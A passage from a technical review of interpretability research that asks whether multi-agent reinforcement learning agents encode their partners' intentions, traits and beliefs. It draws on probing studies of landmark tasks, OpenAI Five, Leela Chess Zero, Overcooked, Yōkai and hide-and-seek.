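For their main probes, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode. This order determines where each partner's position appears in an agent's observation. If it were fixed, an agent could learn that the partner in a particular slot nearly always takes landmark 2, and shuffling prevents it from relying on such a rule. Some preferences survived the shuffling, which may be why the probes on the observations and actions scored slightly above 33%.

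The habits also affected how well the agents worked with new partners. Matiisen and colleagues paired one trained agent with two scripted "Sheldon" agents, which each went straight to a fixed landmark and left one landmark free. In the training run described above, agent 3 and its scripted partners covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in 5% when landmark 1 was free and 2% when landmark 2 was free. Agent 3 and its usual partners did so in 48% of episodes.

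The scripted partners' targets should have been easy to predict, because these partners never changed course. An agent that chose its landmark based on where its partners were going would have taken the free one. Agent 3 had apparently learned to rely on the other two staying away from landmark 3. Agents that train together can coordinate through a shared habit instead of by predicting each other's intentions.

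Matiisen and colleagues tried two other changes. In one, all three agents shared a single network. In the other, each position had an ensemble of policies, so that an agent met more varied partners. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | With the partners from training | With two fixed-landmark partners |
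|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| One shared network | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Ensemble of policies | 60.8% | 29.5% |

The ensembles did best with familiar partners, but they still developed favourite landmarks and did worst with scripted partners. Shuffled agents did about equally well with both kinds of partner, but they and their scripted partners still failed to cover all the landmarks in about 60% of episodes. The 55–80% predictions were based on the hidden states of this same kind of agent.

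Some of these failures may be due to clumsy steering or to landmarks that were too close together. But collisions were ten to sixteen times as frequent with scripted partners as with familiar ones across all four training methods. This could be because the trained agents often headed for landmarks that were already taken, although a partner that goes straight to its spot may also cause collisions.

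The task may not require a full prediction. Matiisen and colleagues point out that an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free, not which other agent goes where. They suggest this is why the probes never reached 100%, even in the last steps. The kitchen agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues fit the same pattern, since their hidden states contained less information about a partner's abilities when the agents could not influence which job the partner did.

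### What an agent's own target gives away

An agent that encodes its own target also encodes some information about the other agents' targets. Matiisen and colleagues don't make the following calculation, but it uses only the structure of the task. A random guess at another agent's landmark is right one time in three. Suppose that the three agents always take different landmarks, and that the probe can decode from the hidden state that the observing agent is heading for landmark 1. The other agent must be heading for landmark 2 or 3, so a guess is right half the time. Accuracy rises by 17 percentage points without any information about that particular agent.

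The gain is smaller if the probe can't read the agent's own target perfectly. If it reads the target correctly a share q of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the other two landmarks, its accuracy for another agent is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1+q).$$

This gives 33% when q is one third, 47.5% when q is 0.9, and 50% when q is 1. The gain also shrinks if agents sometimes end up at the same landmark. If another agent ends up at the observing agent's landmark in 20% of episodes, picking one of the other two landmarks is right only 40% of the time.

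Own-target information alone would give 50% accuracy, so it could explain all of the accuracy at the bottom of the preprint's range. At the top, 70%, it could explain at most 17 of the 37 points above chance. In the journal version, it could explain 17 of the 22 points above chance at 55%, and 17 of the 47 at 80%. Accuracy rose during the episode, so the part that own-target information can't explain is probably smallest early on, when a correct prediction would be the best evidence of an encoded intention, and largest near the end, when the agents are close to their landmarks.

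The probes did worse on the second hidden layer than on the first, which counts against the explanation that they were only working out the other agents' landmarks by elimination. The second layer is next to the output, so one would expect it to encode the agent's own target at least as clearly as the first layer does, and elimination should then work at least as well there.

Researchers could settle the question by reanalyzing the same recordings. They could take only the episodes in which the observing agent ended up at landmark 1 and all three agents were at different landmarks, then train a probe on the observing agent's hidden state to predict which of the other two landmarks a given partner took. The observing agent's own target is the same in all these episodes, so the probe can't use it to predict the partner's choice, and chance is 50%. Researchers could then repeat this for landmarks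 2 and 3 and compare each score with the nearest-landmark guess. This would show how much information the hidden state adds beyond the agent's own target and that guess.

### Dota 2: reading plans from OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base in games that last about 45 minutes. They destroy towers and other buildings along the way, so an attack on a building is a natural example of an intention with a visible result. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. Five copies of one recurrent network control the team's five characters, called heroes. Each copy has its own hidden state and chooses an action 7.5 times a second.

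Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained what they call hidden state decoders to predict future events from this network. The label for an event is 1 just before it happens and decays going back in time:

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900},$$

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. At 7.5 steps a second, 900 steps are two minutes. The label is therefore about 0.78 when the event is 30 seconds away, 0.47 at 90 seconds and 0.08 at five minutes. A decoder's output combines how likely the event is with how soon it will come, so it can't be read as a probability.

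The training system processed games in slices of 34 seconds, and many events fall outside the slice in which an attack begins. For these events, the decoder's prediction at the end of the slice replaces the missing label, and its value shrinks for moments earlier in the slice. Over many games, this passes information about an event back to moments well before it. Reinforcement learning commonly estimates future reward in the same way.

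Raiman and colleagues scored the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, after choosing a threshold on 4,000 others. Predictions of the team's own objectives, such as whether a hero would destroy a tower, were best at version 10,000 of the network. Predictions of enemy objectives, namely whether the opponents would destroy one of the team's buildings, kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Later versions also allowed correct predictions further in advance. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the network plans objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

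The examples from the match against OG mostly concern OpenAI Five's own plans. In the first game, the decoders indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to succeed. Berner and colleagues describe a more revealing case, in which two heroes attacked a tower and the decoder's prediction that they would help destroy it rose. The prediction fell to zero when human players chased them off, but half a minute later the team's computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower without the heroes' help. The decoder had predicted what the heroes would do rather than whether the tower would fall.

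There is no comparable example for the opponents. A badly damaged building surrounded by enemies will probably fall soon, and the network's roughly 16,000 inputs include the health and position of visible units. Predicting that fall is much like extrapolating a movement. Raiman and colleagues don't compare their decoders with decoders trained on the raw observations, so it is unclear how many of the enemy-objective predictions came before an attack was visible.

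Their decoders are also small multi-layer networks, so they may have done more of the work themselves than a linear probe could.

The decoders for buildings left the agent's network unchanged, but Berner and colleagues report that, "for historical reasons", the decoder for the probability of winning sent a very small training signal back into the network. The network's information about who will win therefore comes partly, if only slightly, from that signal.

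Ordinary training may have had a larger effect. The same recurrent layer feeds both the choice of actions and an estimate of future reward, and each team's reward has the other team's reward subtracted from it. If the opponents are about to earn points by destroying a tower, the network needs to encode something about this to estimate its own future reward accurately. This would help explain why enemy objectives could be decoded. The network may therefore encode that a building will fall without encoding which opponents plan to attack it or by what route.

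### When the opponent is a copy

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The games used to score the decoders were also self-play, so the opponents were versions of the same network. If the network tends to attack the middle tower whenever it is ahead after twelve minutes, then the time and the score predict both its own attack and the enemy's. A decoder could therefore predict the enemy's attack from information about the network's own habits, without any information about that particular enemy.

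This could also explain part of the improvement over training. In self-play, both sides change together, so enemy attacks may have become more regular, and therefore easier to predict, as the policy matured. Running every version on the same recorded games would show how much of the improvement came from better prediction and how much from more predictable attacks. Raiman and colleagues ran this kind of test for win probability, using a match against OG, and found that later versions' estimates were closer to those of the network that had played the match.

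A study of simulated driving also suggests that self-play makes other agents more predictable. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one policy by reinforcement learning in self-play and another by imitating recorded human driving. They divided the area around the car into 64 cells and trained linear probes to predict which cell another vehicle would be in one to four seconds later. Probes on the self-play policy did better than probes on the imitating policy. Probes on the self-play policy's raw input also did better than probes on the imitating policy's, even though the self-play policy received only one time step and the imitating policy received five. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play traffic is easier to predict.

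Jeon and colleagues subtracted the score of the raw-input probe, so their results also show how much the networks add. On average, both policies' internal states were better than the raw input at predicting where other vehicles would go, though the imitating policy's absolute F1 scores (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) were low, at under 10%. Before collisions, the signal for nearby vehicles became strong only in the last ten steps, or one second, which the researchers consider too late to avoid a crash. The self-play policy crashed so rarely that its collision results rest on few cases.

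A cleaner test uses partners whose behaviour an agent can't guess from its own habits. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that agents that learn together can succeed through a pre-arranged convention. It then pairs a learning agent with two fixed partners that repeat cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. The agent can't use a convention to work out where in the cycle its partners are. Recurrent agents learned to identify the cycles and predict the next actions, while agents without memory did worse. The evidence comes from the agents' performance and the statistical dependence of their actions on past observations, not from probes, but it shows that a network can learn from reward alone to predict partners unlike itself.

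For OpenAI Five, the closest thing to such a test is the match against OG. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower, and the prediction disappeared when a human player came to defend it. Five minutes into the first game, the estimated probability of winning dropped after the team unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession. Raiman and colleagues attribute some wrong predictions to hidden information and the human players' unpredictability. But the match provides only examples from two games, which can't be compared with the scores from 1,000 self-play games. Scoring the enemy-objective decoder on a large set of games against people, such as the more than 7,000 that OpenAI Five played online in April 2019, would show how much of the decoder's accuracy depends on the opponent being a copy of OpenAI Five.

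### The opponent's reply in chess

The question is unusually precise in chess, because a good move often depends on one particular reply. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. It is trained on self-play games in which the search chose the moves for both sides, and it learns to reproduce the search's preferences. It never has to output the opponent's reply, but its training targets depend on a search that included such replies.

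Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a much weaker one doesn't. The player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. From the network's activations on the starting position, a simple probe identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy. They also trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, a control that the landmark and Dota 2 studies lack. Its accuracy was 15%, so the structure of the board and the probe's own training can't explain the result.

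Jenner and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on this information. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, and they replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the destination of the player's own third move, the probability of the correct first move fell by an amount that would take it from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations on the destination of the opponent's reply had no similar effect.

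The network may still take the reply into account. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this result. First, the replies in their puzzles are mostly obvious, because they kept only puzzles in which even the weak network gave the reply a probability of at least 50%. Second, suppose a sacrifice wins because the opponent's best reply, capturing the piece, still loses. If an intervention removes this reply from the network's calculation, only worse replies are left, and the sacrifice looks even better. The probability of the correct move doesn't fall, so the test shows no effect even if the network had considered the reply.

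A follow-up by Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, probed for the opponent's moves directly. The probes found the destinations of both the second and the fourth move with high accuracy. But probes on the untrained network also did notably better on the second move than on later ones, so some of the accuracy for that move may come from the position itself. Cruz again found no significant direct effect from altering activations on the opponent's squares, as long as the opponent's move went to a square that the player's moves didn't use.

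The opponent's fourth move was harder to decode than the player's own fifth, although it comes sooner. Cruz suggests that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The choice of puzzles may also contribute. Each puzzle has a single winning move at each of the player's turns, and Jenner and colleagues filtered for puzzles in which the opponent's second move was fairly predictable. Neither condition applies to the fourth move, so the opponent may have had several equally good options, in which case no network could have reliably predicted the choice.

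A probe may also decode future moves from a line of play that the network goes on to reject. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the winning move but its final output doesn't. The later moves of the winning line were still decodable in these positions. The last layers had shifted towards safer moves, and steering the network against this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

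All these experiments concern the best reply. The network receives every position from the perspective of the player to move, so it processes its opponent's positions exactly as it processes its own. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position, not the earlier moves. Leela's hidden state before a sacrifice would therefore be the same whether the opponent always accepts sacrifices or always declines them, and no probe could distinguish these opponents.

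## Traits and beliefs: whether agents encode what kind of partner they have

The chess network has no record of earlier moves, so it can't distinguish a cautious opponent from a reckless one. A trait like caution is a hidden variable that an agent has to infer from its co-player's behaviour over the episode. To encode it, a network needs memory and training that favours collecting this evidence.

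### How evidence about a partner adds up

Suppose that half of all partners in the kitchen are fast and act on three steps out of four, while the other half are slow and act on one step out of four. After t observations, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a partner is fast:

$$\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid o_1,\dots,o_t)}{P(\text{slow}\mid o_1,\dots,o_t)} = \frac{P(\text{fast})}{P(\text{slow})}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{P(o_k\mid \text{fast})}{P(o_k\mid \text{slow})}.$$

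Each action by the partner multiplies the odds that it is fast by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each pause divides them by 3. If the partner acts, pauses, acts and acts again, the odds go from 1 to 3, back to 1, then to 3 and finally 9, which is a probability of 90%.

On a logarithmic scale, this is a running total that goes up by log 3 with every action and down by log 3 with every pause. A recurrent network also updates its hidden state step by step, so a single unit could hold the total, and the network wouldn't need to store the individual moves.

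Behavior in real kitchens is harder to interpret. A partner waiting for soup to cook would stand still whether it was fast or slow, so that pause should leave the odds unchanged. A partner that only fetches onions provides no evidence about how fast it serves.

Designers can build this kind of updating into an agent. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an Overcooked agent that compares each of its partner's actions with the actions predicted for several types of partner. It updates its belief about which type its partner is, then acts as if the most likely type is correct. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether something similar emerges from training on reward alone.

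### Partners with different speeds

Mon-Williams and colleagues gave each partner two cooldowns, one for the subtask of preparing ingredients and one for serving soup. A cooldown is the number of steps between the partner's actions. During training, they drew both cooldowns at random from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. In the tests, they drew them from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10, so most combinations were new to the agent.

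Besides the ordinary Overcooked actions, the learning agent had one that set its partner's current subtask. If the partner was slow at serving, the agent could send it to fetch onions instead. The best instruction therefore depended on how fast the partner was at each subtask.

The main comparison is between three recurrent agents:

| Agent | Partners in training | Sets the partner's subtask | How well probes read the partner's speeds |
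|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Varied | Yes | Best |
| Single-partner | Always the same one | Yes | In between |
| Non-influential | Varied | No | Worst |

For the probes, Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded hidden states with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, though the appendix gives the number of test partners as 24. They averaged each episode's hidden states from the start to time t, for different values of t, and trained a linear probe on these averages to identify the partner's speed at one of the two subtasks. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on random vectors.

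At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than the baseline. Their accuracy then rose for all three agents, as one would expect if evidence about the partner accumulates. Surprisingly, accuracy was lowest for the non-influential agent, lower even than for an agent trained with only one partner. Experience with varied partners was evidently not enough to make speed easy to decode. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerges when an agent can influence its partner's behaviour.

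The behavioural results fit this account. Across the five layouts, the full agent earned more than both the single-partner agent and an agent without memory. Its partners also spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at, so its instructions must have depended on something related to the partner's abilities.

### What else the speed probes could be reading

Averaging the hidden states combines information across time steps, as memory would. Suppose a network without memory registers only whether the pot is full. The pot will be full more of the time with a partner that is quick with onions, so the average over 200 steps contains information about the partner's speed even though no single hidden state does. This could explain why the probes beat the baseline for every agent, including the one that had only ever played with one partner. Comparing the probes with random vectors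 can't rule this out, because random vectors contain no information about the game. Probes on averaged observations, or on an untrained network, would be a better comparison.

The averaging alone can't explain the differences between the agents, since the researchers treated all three alike. The agents also had different experiences during the tests. According to the appendix, the non-influential agent's partner changed subtask halfway through an episode, so the agent may have had no evidence about one of the partner's two speeds until then. The full agent could switch its partner between subtasks at any time. It also tended to give partners the work they were good at, so a probe could infer a partner's speeds partly from its current subtask.

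Researchers could remove these differences by feeding the same recorded episodes to all three networks and probing the resulting hidden states. A fourth agent, trained with a single partner it does not control, would help separate the effects of control and variety.

Each agent in the comparison also comes from the training run with the highest reward out of five in its layout. The confidence intervals therefore reflect variation between episodes, not between training runs.

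Mon-Williams and colleagues tuned the task to make partner modelling worthwhile. They gave the learning agent a cooldown of 2 because a faster agent settled on a policy that ignored its partner's properties. The control action is also artificial, because these partners always obeyed, whereas a human cook who is asked to serve can refuse or misunderstand. All the experiments used one game, with kitchens of at most five by five squares.

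### When the partner changes, and when the agent can't see it

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner in the middle of an episode. An agent that treats speed as permanently fixed adapts slowly. In the example above, a fast partner will typically have acted 75 times and paused 25 times after 100 steps. If a slow partner then replaces it, the odds take about another 100 steps to return to even. For an observer that allows for a 1% chance of a change at every step, the odds level off at about 200 to 1, and four pauses in a row are enough to make "slow" more likely.

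The researchers therefore trained a separate agent on 600-step episodes, half of which included a switch of partner at an unpredictable time. In the tests, a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving was replaced at step 300 by one with the opposite strengths. In all three layouts, soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent shifted its partner's work from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving.

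The hidden states also shifted. Mon-Williams and colleagues plotted them with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. Before the switch, the points lay roughly where they did in episodes with a constant partner of the first kind, and afterwards they moved to where they lay with the second kind. But the partner was also doing a different job after the switch, so the hidden states would have moved even if they encoded only its current subtask. The recovery in soup production is therefore better evidence that the agent adapted to the new partner's abilities.

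A third experiment used "blind" agents, which observed only their own position, their orientation and what they held. Their partners only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. Blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

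Mon-Williams and colleagues interpret this as partner modelling, but they report only the blind agents' behaviour, not probes of their hidden states. A blind agent needs memory just to find its way around and keep track of what it has tried, which could explain much of the gap between 9.43 and 1.08. The comparison with the single-partner agents is more informative, since both kinds of agent have memory. Even so, an agent might cope with varied partners by following a simple rule, such as fetching onions whenever an attempt to collect soup fails. That rule depends on the state of the pot and doesn't require an estimate of the partner's competence.

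### Skill without a control action

A newer Overcooked study found that an agent's hidden state encoded a trait of its partner even though the agent couldn't give the partner orders. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the agent in many different kitchens with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training, and so with different levels of skill. The probe's task was to classify partners by stage.

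In the example network they analysed, the probe beat chance throughout the episode and became more accurate as the episode went on. The probe read activations from single time steps, not averages, so any accumulated evidence had to be in the network or in the visible state of the kitchen. An agent trained only by self-play showed no such improvement. That agent lacked varied partners, but it also wasn't trained, as the main agent was, to predict the next state of the game. Because the next state includes the partner's next position, this training directly rewards information about the partner's behaviour. The encoding of skill is therefore less clearly emergent than the encoding of speed in the kitchens of Mon-Williams and colleagues.

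Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agent acts differently with partners of different skill in the same situation. They recorded 8,000 episodes with partners from each stage and picked out states that the agent had visited more than ten times with each. For every such state s they computed the mutual information between the agent's action A and the partner's stage Z,

$$I(A;Z\mid s)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{z}D_{KL}\big(\pi(a\mid s,z)\,\|\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)\big),$$

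where the average policy on the right is taken over the three stages. It is zero if the partner's stage makes no difference to the action. In all five test layouts, and for each of eight agents, the average was higher than when they shuffled the stage labels.

In one state, for example, the agent was holding an onion, with two onions already in the upper pot and one in the nearer pot. It usually used the nearer pot with a well-trained partner, but with a poorly trained one it went more often to the upper pot, where its onion would complete a soup. Because the state was the same, the difference had to come from the agent's memory of the episode. The agent may have remembered only the partner's last few moves, which would also differ between the two partners, rather than estimating the partner's skill.

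Zhang and colleagues then applied the same classifiers to the agent's hidden states in games with 73 people. Participants whom the classifiers placed in the "late" group reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was weak. The classifiers had therefore picked up something that was not entirely specific to the artificial partners.

### Inferring a strategy in the prisoner's dilemma

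A co-player's strategy can be harder to infer than its speed, because what the co-player reveals may depend on how the agent treats it. Weis and colleagues studied only the iterated prisoner's dilemma, played over 100 rounds. Each player earns 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

An agent might face an opponent that always cooperates or one that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's last move. Against the first, always defecting earns 200 points and always cooperating earns 100. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns only 2 points, while always cooperating still earns 100. The two opponents behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so it has to defect at least once to tell them apart. Defecting once against tit-for-tat and then returning to cooperation loses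 the agent one point, because the two rounds earn 2 − 1 instead of 1 + 1.

Weis and colleagues drew each of their fixed opponents' five probabilities of cooperating uniformly between 0 and 1. An ideal observer doesn't need to remember the order of the rounds to estimate them. It only has to count how often the opponent cooperated (c) and defected (d) after each outcome, and its estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{c+1}{c+d+2}.$$

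If the opponent cooperated after six out of eight rounds of mutual cooperation, the estimate for that situation is 7/10.

When Weis and colleagues trained agents against only these random strategies, the agents learned to settle on the best response to a particular opponent within an episode. The weights don't change during an episode, so the agents must have adapted through their hidden state, a vector of 128 numbers. Agents trained by reward alone adapted as well as agents that were also trained to predict their observations. The reward-only agents are better evidence that opponent modelling can emerge without being built in, because training agents to predict their observations comes close to building it in.

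More evidence comes from an experiment in which agents trained in a pool of fixed strategies and other learners came to cooperate with each other. The agents ended up defecting when the researchers told each one at the start what kind of opponent it had, by giving it a fixed opponent's five probabilities or a blank label for another learner. They also defected when the researchers removed the fixed strategies from the pool.

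Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An opponent can extort an adaptive agent by making cooperation the agent's best available reply while keeping more than half of the gains. New agents trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to extort it. When two extortioners met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, although the agents trained by reward alone sometimes fell back into defection later. If agents know from the start whom they are facing, they have less need to adapt during the episode, and the pressure to cooperate disappears.

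All of this evidence is behavioural. Weis and colleagues report rewards and cooperation rates but no probes of the hidden state. An agent might reach a best response by trying defection and continuing if it increases its reward, without estimating any of the opponent's probabilities. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) likewise notes that a language model can earn a good payoff by exploiting regularities in actions or rewards. A probe could test for such estimates directly by trying to read each of the five probabilities from the hidden state, with the opponent's recent moves as a baseline.

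### What would show that an agent encodes a belief

Beliefs are harder to probe for than traits because the game engine records a partner's speed, for example, but not what the partner believes is in the pot. Researchers have to infer this belief from what the partner has seen or decode it from the partner's own network.

Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition. If H(i) is everything that agent i has observed and done, then its belief about the state S of the world, and its belief about agent j's belief, are

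$$B^0(i)=p(S\mid H(i)), \qquad B^1(i)=p\big(B^0(j)\mid H(i)\big).$$

They illustrate the difference with a game in which player 1 faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Player 1 can open a door or listen. Each time it listens, the tiger has a 50% chance of growling, which reveals its location to player 1. Player 2 is further away and can hear a growl but can't tell which door it came from. After a growl, player 2 still gives each door a 50% chance of hiding the tiger, but it now knows that player 1 knows where the tiger is.

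In most games the two kinds of belief are much harder to separate. Suppose the partner in the kitchen is right 90% of the time about whether the pot is full. A probe for "my partner thinks the pot is full" can then reach 90% accuracy by detecting only whether the pot is full. It would be wrong every time the partner had a false belief, so researchers have to measure its accuracy on those moments separately.

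A probe could predict even false beliefs well from the agent's own memory of how the pot used to be. A stricter test would use pairs of episodes that differ only in what the partner saw. In one, the partner looks back while the agent empties the pot, and in the other it doesn't. The pot and the agent's memory of it are the same in both. If a probe can still distinguish the two episodes many steps later, when the partner's position and direction no longer differ between them, the network has kept a record of what its partner knows.

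Two earlier studies are similar but test something else. In the study by Labash and colleagues, the agent has to account for what a dominant agent can currently see, but not for what it believes after the scene has changed. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested for false beliefs, but in their separate observer network. The basic version of that network could only predict what an agent would do, and an extended version learned to report beliefs because the researchers trained it to.

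### Hidden cards in Yōkai

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling (2025), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, studied a cooperative card game that rewards players for working out what their partners know. In the smaller version, two players sort nine face-down cards into three groups by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint. The other player sees which cards their partner looked at, but not the colours. Players score more if they end the game early, before they have seen every card themselves.

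For example, suppose an agent remembers that card 1 is blue. Its partner looks at cards 1 and 2 and then puts card 1 next to card 2. The agent can infer that card 2 is probably blue too, because the partner has seen both cards and wants to group them by colour.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained linear probes on the agents' activations to predict the colour of each card. The probes did well in the early and middle parts of a game and worse towards the end. They measure the agent's own knowledge of the cards. If the agent had inferred a colour from its partner's moves, that would be indirect evidence that it took the partner's knowledge into account, but the reported accuracy doesn't separate inferred colours from those the agent had seen. Testing the probes only on cards that the partner had looked at and the agent hadn't would isolate the inferred colours.

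The researchers also tested the inference in the example above directly, by ranking the agents' possible actions from most to least probable. Moves that required only the agent's memory had an average rank of about 13 in both agents tested. The move that required the inference from the partner's behaviour had an average rank of 87 in one agent and 99 in the other, compared with about 30 for plainly wrong moves. The agents showed no sign of drawing the inference in this situation.

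The agents also played poorly with other partners. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the success rate fell by 88.5% on average, which suggests that the agents had relied on private conventions. The best agent, which had perfect memory of the cards it had seen, won 71.8% of its games with its usual partner and never successfully ended one early. People won 95% of their games and ended 65% early, although only five participants took part, playing 25 games.

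These agents may not have learned Yōkai well enough for beliefs to be useful. The results show that agents can fail to learn to reason about a partner's knowledge even when a game rewards it, but they don't rule out that agents trained by reward could learn it.

### Beliefs about beliefs as a training signal

Other researchers have trained networks specifically to predict beliefs. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) gave each agent two extra outputs, one for its own beliefs about the game and one for what it thinks the other agents believe. They call the latter second-order beliefs, which Moreno and colleagues label B¹. If a door is locked but another agent believes it is unlocked, the correct second-order belief is "unlocked". Agents earned extra reward for predicting each other's beliefs accurately.

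Oguntola and colleagues tested this in a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target, though neither the team nor its adversary knows which at first. The team's members observe a weighted sum of their distances to the target, while the adversary must infer the target from their movements. The team scores more by getting close to the target and keeping the adversary away from it. With the extra reward, the team's average score rose from 2.21 to 2.76. When only the adversary received it, the adversary's score rose from −15.17 to −14.01. But the researchers don't report how accurate the second-order predictions were, either overall or when the other agent was wrong. The extra reward also encourages agents to seek situations where others' beliefs are easy to predict, which could account for some of the improvement.

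Moreno and colleagues trained agents to predict B⁰ and B¹, using the other players' recorded observations as training data. In a grid-world version of rock-paper-scissors, these agents received more reward than agents trained on reward alone, and those that predicted B¹ received more than those that predicted only B⁰. This suggests that information about beliefs can be useful, and that the agents trained on reward alone had not learned to use it as well.

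Moreno and colleagues also attached belief predictors to the ordinary agents, but blocked the predictors' training signal from reaching the recurrent networks, so the predictors worked much like probes. The researchers report that types of agent with better predictions of B⁰ tended to earn more reward. But B⁰ here concerns the items that players have collected, and the researchers don't report whether the ordinary agents' hidden states contained information about their opponents' beliefs.

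Language models provide more direct evidence. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024), researchers have used simple linear models on a language model's activations to distinguish the belief states of several agents. But language models learn from text that often states what people believe, whereas an agent in Overcooked or Yōkai would have to learn from rewards that its partner's beliefs matter.

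## Hidden positions and lines of sight: what hide-and-seek agents do and do not show

A co-player's beliefs depend largely on what it has seen. In hide-and-seek, the reward depends on who can see whom, so one might expect skilled agents to carry information about where the others are and which way they are facing. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained the best-known agents of this kind, including hiders that build shelters and lock away the tools seekers could use to get in. They examined only the agents' behaviour and memory for boxes, and did not probe the networks for information about other agents.

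### What each agent observes

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, every hider earns 1 point if the whole team is out of the seekers' sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' rewards are the reverse. An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, when the seekers can't move and neither team earns or loses points. Agents can grab nearby objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

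Each agent receives the positions and velocities of objects and other agents rather than images, but the simulation masks anything behind a wall or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. Each agent also has 30 range sensors pointing in all directions, which may register that something is close behind it. The description on OpenAI's project web page, that the agent has no information about masked objects, is therefore slightly too strong.

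The policy network uses an attention layer to weigh the visible items against each other and combine them. The result goes to a recurrent layer of 256 units, which is the network's only memory.

As in the landmark task, a separate value network estimates future reward during training only. It observes everything, including what the walls hide, but shares no weights with the policy network, so anything the policy network encodes about unseen agents is emergent. But when Baker and colleagues masked the value network's inputs too, the agents never got past the third of the six phases below with the same amount of computation.

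### Six phases of strategy

| Phase | New behaviour | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the fort | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
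| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

These counts come from the researchers' description of the main training runs. In their tests of training scale, they report that agents needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence. Box surfing works because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent push itself along while holding the box it is standing on.

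A closed fort hides the hiders from every seeker, wherever the seekers stand and whichever way they face. Building one is the hiders' best strategy, so they have less need to know where the seekers are.

### Locked ramps: prediction or habit?

Hiders lock the ramps while the seekers are still frozen, which looks like foresight. The hiders' network may predict, within the episode, that the seekers will fetch a ramp. It may instead have learned a rule, such as "if a ramp is in view during preparation, drag it away and lock it". Hiders that happened to do this would have been found less often, so training would have made it more common even if the network never predicted what a seeker would do.

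The training method makes such a habit easy to acquire. It credits each action with a weighted sum of differences of the form

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \gamma = 0.998,$$

where r is the reward and V is the value network's estimate of future reward. Locking a ramp during preparation earns nothing at the time. But if free ramps have often led to discovery in the past, V should rise when a hider locks one. If it rises from 20 to 30, the difference is 0 + 0.998 × 30 − 20 = 9.94, and locking becomes more likely. Any forecast of what seekers do with ramps can therefore sit in the value network, which the hiders don't have when they play.

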